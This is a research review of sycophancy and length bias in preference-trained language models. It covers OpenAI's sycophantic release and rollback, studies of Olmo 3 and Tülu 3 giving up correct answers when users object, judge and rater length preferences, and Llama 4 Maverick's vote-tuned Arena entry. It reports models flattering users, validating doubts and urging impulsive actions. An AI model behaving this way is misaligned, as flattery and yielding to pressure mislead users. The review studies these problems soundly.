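OpenAI saw only faint warning signs before release. Offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. Users seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company chose to follow the users' ratings over the testers' impressions.

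The released model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and started a full rollback the next day. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B test results are good, and to test for sycophancy before release.

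The A/B test counted side-by-side preferences, usage, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, some of which training had also rewarded. In the statistical model of a judge, this is the case where $b$ and $b'$ are both positive, with a crowd of users as the judge. As with an LLM judge's verdicts, more ratings would have reduced the noise but not the bias. A user who rates one pleasant reply also can't report what months of such replies will do. The Allen Institute faced a similar conflict with Olmo 3 and trusted its staff's informal reading over the benchmark scores.

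OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements for the separate changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed. OpenAI also did not compare selected data with a random sample, so the episode was not a test of data selection.

### Sycophancy before and after preference training

Open models allow a cleaner comparison because some developers publish a copy from every training stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports three sycophancy tests on three such models. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers after SFT and after preference training.

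| Test | SmolLM3 3B | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Adopts the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validates the user or avoids criticism | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised four of the nine scores, and the average change across all nine was only 0.3 points. Most of the sycophancy was already present by the end of SFT. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences could still be a cause, because commercial models that had been through preference training generated much of the SFT data.

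Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in Olmo 3. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. The user then objected, either without suggesting another answer (11 wordings) or by suggesting a wrong one (six wordings). They also trained new models on parts of the preference data. The figures are the percentage of correct answers that the model abandoned.

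| Starting model and preference data | Bare objection | Objection naming a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 after SFT | 12.5 | 97.5 |
| + full preference data | 31.6 | 96.7 |
| + pairs judged by GPT-4.1 only | 21.1 | 97.0 |
| + size-based pairs only | 38.1 | 98.7 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 11.4 | 71.4 |
| + its own judged pairs | 7.0 | 61.2 |
| + size-based pairs, same prompts | 27.0 | 59.7 |

The largest increases came from the size-based pairs, which no judge had labelled. Judged pairs raised the rate less in Olmo 3 and lowered it in Tülu 3, so a judge's bias toward agreement can't be the main cause. Blank and colleagues argue that the trained model learns the difference between the two models that wrote its data. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers, gave way to 13.6% of bare objections, while Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected answers, gave way to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models,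 the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

The content of the pairs seemed harmless. According to Claude Sonnet 5, the chosen answers agreed with users no more than the rejected ones did. When only one answer endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one in 10.6% of cases.

The second column of the table makes the result harder to interpret. When the user named a wrong answer, Olmo 3 gave way almost every time, both before and after preference training. Qwen3 0.6B hardly ever gave way to a bare objection, but it gave way 59.1% of the time when the user named a wrong answer. Its low rate on bare objections may mean only that it repeats its answer when the user doesn't suggest another. Some of the bare objections are also commands, such as to correct the answer immediately, so a model that follows instructions better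 could look more sycophantic.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain some of the disagreement between studies. They measure two quantities, which they call the lead and the push. The lead is the log-odds of the model's own answer over the one the user suggests, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times larger, so a post-trained model may change its answer less often while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

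In conversation, by contrast, base models mostly kept a correct answer when the user merely doubted it, and every trained model dropped it more often than its base did, even after SFT alone. DPO then reduced this behaviour in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2. All three studies found that preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to drop a correct answer after a bare objection or a rebuttal, and each found the opposite effect in an Olmo model. An LLM judge labelled the preference data for both Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, so using a judge does not by itself determine whether preference training increases or reduces the behaviour.

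### Attempts to filter it out

Removing the preference pairs that seemed most responsible for sycophancy did not reduce it in Olmo 3. Blank and colleagues measured how the model's internal activations changed during DPO, then removed the 60,000 pairs in which the difference between the chosen and rejected answers best matched that change. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs with the same method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%.

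Blank and colleagues also tried to make the model more sycophantic with a small set of pairs. They scored each size-based pair by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure favoured the chosen answer over the rejected one. Training on the top 25,000 pairs raised sycophancy by at most three points more than training on a random 25,000. The same method worked on an older collection, Tülu 2.5, as it had for the researchers who devised it. In Olmo 3's size-based pairs, the signal appears to be spread thinly across nearly all the pairs, and a random 75,000 were enough to reproduce the full effect. Blank and colleagues therefore recommend taking chosen and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic.

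Shapira and colleagues propose to correct the reward instead, by subtracting a penalty when an answer agrees with a false claim:

$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big)$$

They prove that this is the smallest change to the trained model that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level. They have not trained a model with it, and it needs a reliable way to detect false claims and agreement with those claims.

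### Does curation select for sycophancy?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. They trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning, with an LLM judge scoring the answers according to a written rubric. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, one rubric rewarded the value and another rewarded its opposite. Claude Opus wrote the rubrics from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy, but the one for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". After 1,000 steps, the models rewarded for the values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of about 3,300 test messages, compared with 36.9% for those rewarded for the opposites and 37.9% for training with a neutral judge. The models rewarded for a value agreed inappropriately more often than those rewarded for its opposite for all 20 values, and the gap grew throughout training.

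So a judge's instructions can make a model more sycophantic. But the effect was small, even though the researchers had picked values that were likely to produce it, and 20 random values gave differences in both directions. The experiment also changed the reward, not the choice of training examples. There is still no evidence that ordinary curation by judge score makes models more sycophantic. The suspicion rests mostly on Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that LLM judges choose flattering answers more often than people do.

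AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are unlikely to settle the question. No one seems to have published a count of the prompts in either benchmark that state a user's opinion. At least a quarter of the Chatbot Arena conversations sampled by Bhattacharjee and colleagues (12,759 of up to 50,000) contained a claim of some kind, but many of the claims were valid. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from the same site but keeps only difficult ones, so its share of stated opinions may differ.

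Suppose that 5% of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, or about 40, contained a mistaken opinion, and that training raised how often the model agreed with that opinion from 30% to 50%. About eight answers would change, and even if all of them went from a loss to a win, the win rate would rise by only one percentage point, which is less than its standard error. Adding more such prompts wouldn't help as long as the judge is biased toward agreement, because it would score the extra sycophancy as an improvement.

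A proper test would start from an ordinary pool such as UltraFeedback and build three training sets of equal size: the pairs with the widest gap in judge score, random pairs labelled by the same judge, and random pairs matched to the selected ones in length. Each set would be used for several DPO runs, all starting from the same SFT model. The test questions would have known answers and come in three versions, in which the user suggests the right answer, a wrong one or nothing. Sycophancy is the rate at which the model gives the wrong answer after the user suggests it, minus the rate at which it gives that answer unprompted. The version with the right suggestion would detect a model that has simply learned to contradict people.

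Scoring such a test doesn't require a judge, but the test has to be large. It would take about 4,100 questions per model to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, like the one between Bhattacharjee and colleagues' rubrics. Fewer would be enough if the models tend to fail on the same questions.

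## Curated data under human evaluation

Almost all the evidence on curation from human evaluation comes from supervised fine-tuning. The AlpaGasus and longest-answer studies asked people to compare a model trained on selected data with one trained on all of Alpaca. Most other human studies also compared models trained on a curated dataset with models trained on a larger or different one. Researchers have usually used an LLM judge to compare models trained on curated data with models trained on a random subset of the same pool.

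### Four studies with human raters

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on their 1,000 hand-picked examples. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of five other models. They preferred LIMA 53% of the time and a same-sized model trained on all of Alpaca 26% of the time. They also preferred LIMA to DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, by 44% to 35%, though a lead at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in ten if they had no preference.

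LIMA and Alpaca were trained on data from different sources, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of selection. A smaller experiment with 7B models came closest to testing it. One model was trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers that had passed the team's filters, and the other on 2,000 unfiltered answers. ChatGPT scored the filtered model 3.83 out of 6 and the unfiltered one 3.33. The filters had removed every answer under 1,200 characters, so some of that gain may reflect ChatGPT's bias toward longer responses.

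Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced the IFD score that Ivison and colleagues later tested on a much larger pool. For a question $Q$ and an answer $A$ it is

$$\text{IFD} = \frac{\text{loss}(A \mid Q)}{\text{loss}(A)}$$

where the loss measures how badly a model predicts the answer, with and without the question. A value close to 1 means that the question barely helps. The rule keeps the highest values below 1 and discards anything above, on the assumption that the answer doesn't fit the question.

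Three people compared the models' answers to 100 instructions, and the majority vote decided each comparison. A LLaMA 7B model trained on the top 5% of Alpaca had 49 wins, 25 ties and 26 losses against the model trained on all of it, a split that chance would produce about once in a hundred times. With the top 10% of WizardLM, the result was 37 wins, 32 ties and 31 losses, no detectable difference, though matching the full set with a tenth of the data is still useful. The larger gain on Alpaca fits the earlier evidence that selection helps most when the pool contains many bad answers, as Alpaca does.

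People preferred the Alpaca selection even though its MMLU score fell from 41.7% to 36.5%. Its score on ARC, a science test, rose from 42.7% to 53.9%. The selected examples mostly ask for stories, lists and explanations, while the lowest-scoring ones ask for a sentence to be rewritten or edited. The rule therefore favours tasks with long answers, and the human study did not adjust for length.

For the comparison with random data, Li and colleagues used ChatGPT as the judge in their main results and put a human evaluation of the alternative rules in an appendix. Two later selection papers, *RICo* (2025) and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), use the same five test sets for pairwise comparisons, with GPT-4 and GPT-4.1-mini as judges.

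In *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation*, Chay-intr, Harnchang and colleagues (2026) also used IFD, picking 1.75 million of 17.85 million translation examples. A larger model then added rules that the translation must follow. Three native Thai speakers preferred the finished 4B model to another company's in 67% of 100 comparisons, counting ties as half. The effect of the selection step was measured with an LLM judge instead. Selection raised the judge's scores by 8.2 points on plain translation and by 0.7 when the prompt contained rules.

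The larger figure is somewhat doubtful because the judge's agreement with the human majority on plain translation was only 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chay-intr and colleagues suggest that the two systems were too similar on that task for a judge or a rater to tell apart easily. But the raters agreed with one another at 0.74 on the same items, so they evidently saw differences that the judge missed.

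The fourth study, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, tested answers written by experts. The main human results from all four are:

| Study | Comparison | Prompts | Raters | Length | Win / tie / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | LIMA v Alpaca 65B | 300 | Crowd workers | Raw votes | 53 / 21 / 26 |
| Zhou and colleagues | LIMA v DaVinci003 | 300 | Crowd workers | Raw votes | 44 / 21 / 35 |
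| Li and colleagues | 5% of Alpaca v all | 100 | Three, by majority | Raw votes | 49 / 25 / 26 |
| Li and colleagues | 10% of WizardLM v all | 100 | Three, by majority | Raw votes | 37 / 32 / 31 |
| Chay-intr and colleagues | Their 4B model v a rival's | 100 | Three native speakers | Raw votes | 67 with ties as half |
| Sencar and colleagues | Expert examples added v not added | 150 | Three team leads (450 judgments) | Raw votes, lengths reported | 51 / 34 / 14 |
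| Sencar and colleagues | Expert pairs also added v examples only | 150 | Three team leads (450 judgments) | Raw votes, similar lengths | 28 / 51 / 21 |

(For Sencar and colleagues, ties include cases in which both answers failed.)

### Assessors who had led the curation

Sencar and colleagues wanted a model whose answers fit a framework drawn from Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Over about a year, seven experts in three teams looked for questions that existing models answered badly, then wrote or approved better answers. Their work produced 2,782 example answers and 5,386 preference pairs. The researchers then trained a 4B model on an existing mixture of nearly three million examples, with and without the new data.

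The three team leads each wrote 50 new test questions. All three then judged every pair of answers without knowing which model had produced each answer. They preferred the model trained with the expert examples in 51.3% of judgments and the baseline in 14.4%. Adding the expert preference pairs as well made no significant difference.

The expert examples had a large effect, and all three assessors agreed on its direction. But their agreement on individual questions was little better than chance (0.18), partly because one assessor judged that both answers had failed in 32% of cases, while the other two did so in about 5%.

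The curated model's answers averaged 340 words and the baseline's 152. Sencar and colleagues describe this as 2.7 times as long, but their own averages give 2.2. The assessors chose the curated model's answer in 78% of the judgments in which they named a winner. Its answer was the longer one for 79% of the questions, so a rater who always picked the longer answer would have produced nearly the same result. The assessors did not judge by length alone, however, since the correlation between the difference in length and the winner was only 0.355.

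The researchers reply that the answers are longer partly because their framework asks for context and a fair account of scholarly disagreement, which the baseline often failed to include. This defence is reasonable, but they accept that it does not rule out a separate preference for length. A third model, trained on the same number of ordinary answers of similar length on the same topics, would have helped to separate the effect of content from that of length. Comparing the two curated models can't do this, even though their answers were about equally long, because it tests only the preference pairs.

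The choice of assessors is a bigger problem. The three assessors had also shaped the standard, led the teams that wrote the training answers, and written the test questions. The same problem arises when GPT-4 both labels the data and evaluates the result. Hiding the models' names doesn't help if an assessor prefers the way their own team answers questions.

Sencar and colleagues checked the narrower worry that assessors might favour the curated models on questions they had written themselves. One did, and the other two did the opposite. This seems to have depended mostly on the questions, since all three assessors gave the curated model its highest win rate on the first team's questions (64%, 94% and 82%). A framework of this kind needs expert judges, but the result would have been much more convincing if those experts had played no part in writing the data.

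### How far people share the judge's tastes

Comparing an LLM judge with human raters can expose the judge's bias only if the raters don't share it. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, taken from votes on Reddit, Stack Exchange and Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o agreed with the human preference on 69% of the test pairs. In the 419 disagreements, it chose the longer answer 248 times and the shorter one 171 times.

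The two kinds of disagreement largely offset each other, so this bias is weaker than it looks. At 69% agreement, 419 disagreements imply about 1,370 pairs, so GPT-4o chose the longer answer 77 more times than people did, or 5.6 percentage points more often. The same calculation gives 4.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 for Llama 4 Scout. The average excess in PRIMEAPE was about the same, and people's preference for longer answers there was roughly two thirds as strong as the judges'.

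LIMA had GPT-4 judge the same answers as the crowd workers, under the same instructions. GPT-4 picked the same winner as the crowd workers in all five comparisons, usually by a wider margin. Excluding ties, people preferred LIMA's answers to the Alpaca model's 67% of the time and to DaVinci003's 56% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred them 79% and 70% of the time. The difference may come from noisier human votes rather than bias in GPT-4, because noise pulls a win rate towards 50%. In either case, someone repeating a result from an LLM judge with human raters should expect a smaller effect.

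Expertise does not seem to remove the preference for longer texts. In *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers evaluated work on 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each piece and was told to make it excellent, good or intermediate. The lawyers preferred the piece with the higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons, but the piece with the higher intended quality was also longer 99.3% of the time.

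The researchers therefore kept the excellent texts and generated new versions of the weaker ones, reversing the difference in length. If the excellent text had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the target for the new weaker text was 1,300. Twelve of the lawyers, who had already seen the original versions, judged 300 of these pairs. They preferred the excellent text 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

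Suppose that the reversal changes only the sign of length's contribution, $\ell$, and leaves everything else, $q$, as it was:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + q + \ell, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + q - \ell$$

Half the difference between the two rates gives $\ell = 13.3$ points, which leaves $q = 7.0$. By this estimate, about two thirds of the lawyers' original preference was associated with length, and they would have chosen the excellent text 57% of the time at equal lengths. The estimate is rough, since the 95% interval for the share of the preference not associated with length runs from 6% to 57%.

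Yang and colleagues warn against calling all of this bias, because the new texts were fresh attempts at the task and the extra words may have contained useful analysis. Other results from the study are more consistent with the lawyers using length as a shortcut. A larger gap in length did not make them more likely to prefer the longer text, as if they noticed only which one was longer. When they scored texts against detailed checklists instead, the higher level got the better score only 54.2% of the time, though the checklists may have missed things that experienced lawyers value.

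These lawyers seem to differ from the readers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, who chose the lengthened version only a third of the time. This may be because those readers saw the same answer rewritten to be longer, while the lawyers saw a new and longer piece of work. People probably dislike words that add little but like additional content, even when they have no time to check it.

An assertive tone can also hide errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive language models' answers were and asked crowd workers to mark the mistakes. Compared with the researchers' own careful annotation, the workers missed more factual errors in the more assertive answers. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. In LFQA-HP-1M, a regression predicted people's choices about as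 well as the LLM judges did. Its weights were 0.59 for coherence, 0.41 for completeness and 0.05 for factuality. The factuality weight probably understates how much readers care about facts, because an automatic tool measured factuality and noisy measures tend to get low weights.

### A model tuned for votes

Llama 4 Maverick shows how much a developer can gain by optimising for human votes. When Meta released the model in April 2025, it announced that an experimental chat version had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, placing second. The tested version, which a note to the announcement described as optimised for conversation, was not the one people could download.

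LMArena responded within days by tightening its rules and stating that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. It also published more than 2,000 of the votes with the answers, and found in an early analysis that style and tone had been important. Under style control, the experimental version ranked fifth. The downloadable version later entered the ordinary ranking at around 32nd.

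Controlling for length and formatting lowered the experimental version by three places, so they explain only a little of the gap between the two versions. Tone and real differences in ability may each explain more. Meta did not describe how it had customised the model, so the episode is not evidence about data selection in particular. It does show that a model ranked highly by real human voters can be one that its makers designed to win those votes.

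### A fair proxy or a poor check

If LLM judges and people have the same preferences, a judge is a reasonable way to predict which model people will choose. GPT-4 preferred the same model as people did in all of LIMA's comparisons, and people's votes in Hu and colleagues' study were closer to the judge's raw verdicts than to the length-controlled ones. For a developer who wants a popular assistant, correcting for a preference that users share may make the metric worse.

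The same overlap makes human votes a weak check on accuracy. In the statistical model, a judge that gives length a weight of 0.5 measures a gain of 0.88 from data chosen only for its length. Human raters who gave length a weight of 0.3 would measure a gain of 0.53, and so would appear to confirm 60% of the judge's result even though quality had not improved. Something like this may have happened with the IFD selection from Alpaca, where people preferred the model trained on the selected data although its MMLU score had dropped by five points.

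Papers on curation usually claim that the selected data is better, which should include being correct. Human preferences support that claim only if there is also evidence that the raters could have noticed mistakes.

### How many judgments a replication needs

Suppose that people really prefer the curated model in a share $p$ of comparisons. To have an 80% chance of telling this from 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

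$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

independent comparisons that do not end in a tie:

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 53% | 2,200 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |

Each of Li and colleagues' comparisons used 100 instructions and produced about 70 verdicts after excluding ties, enough to detect a win rate of roughly 66% or higher. Their result for WizardLM is therefore compatible with either a modest real gain or a modest loss. If a quarter of comparisons end in ties, getting 780 usable verdicts requires about 1,040 prompts.

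Adding raters to each prompt helps much less than adding prompts. If $m$ raters judge each prompt and their votes have a correlation of $\rho$, each prompt is worth $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent votes. Three raters with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 1.9 independent votes, so a study using them would need about 415 prompts and 1,250 votes to match 780 separate comparisons.

Commercial developers already work at this scale. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on one of its models, describes a standard human evaluation of 800 samples with about 65 annotators. Whether that is enough depends on the size of the gain being tested. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rise from 30% to 31% on AlpacaEval, about the size of the gains that Qi and colleagues reported, corresponds to winning 51.2% of direct comparisons, and confirming it would take well over 10,000 judgments. A rise from 25% to 32%, close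 to BeeS's lead over random pairs, corresponds to winning 58.5% and would take about 270 judgments to confirm.

BeeS would therefore be a good candidate for replication. A replication could use the three kinds of training set proposed for the sycophancy test: the selected pairs, random pairs, and random pairs matched to the selected ones in length. Training several models on each set and dividing the prompts among them would account for differences between training runs without requiring more votes.

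The raters should have had no part in building the data and should not know which model wrote which answer. For some prompts, the models should write to a set length, so that the result doesn't depend on a statistical correction for length. Other people, with time and access to sources, should check a sample of the answers for errors without voting on them. An LLM judge should evaluate the same answers, which would show how much of the gain it measures also appears in the human votes.

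None of this is very expensive. The lawyers in JudgmentBench took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, and Yang and colleagues valued the time of most of them at $125 an hour. At those rates, 780 comparisons would take about 25 hours and cost about $3,100. Checking 100 pairs of answers for errors, at 20 minutes a pair, would add about $4,200.
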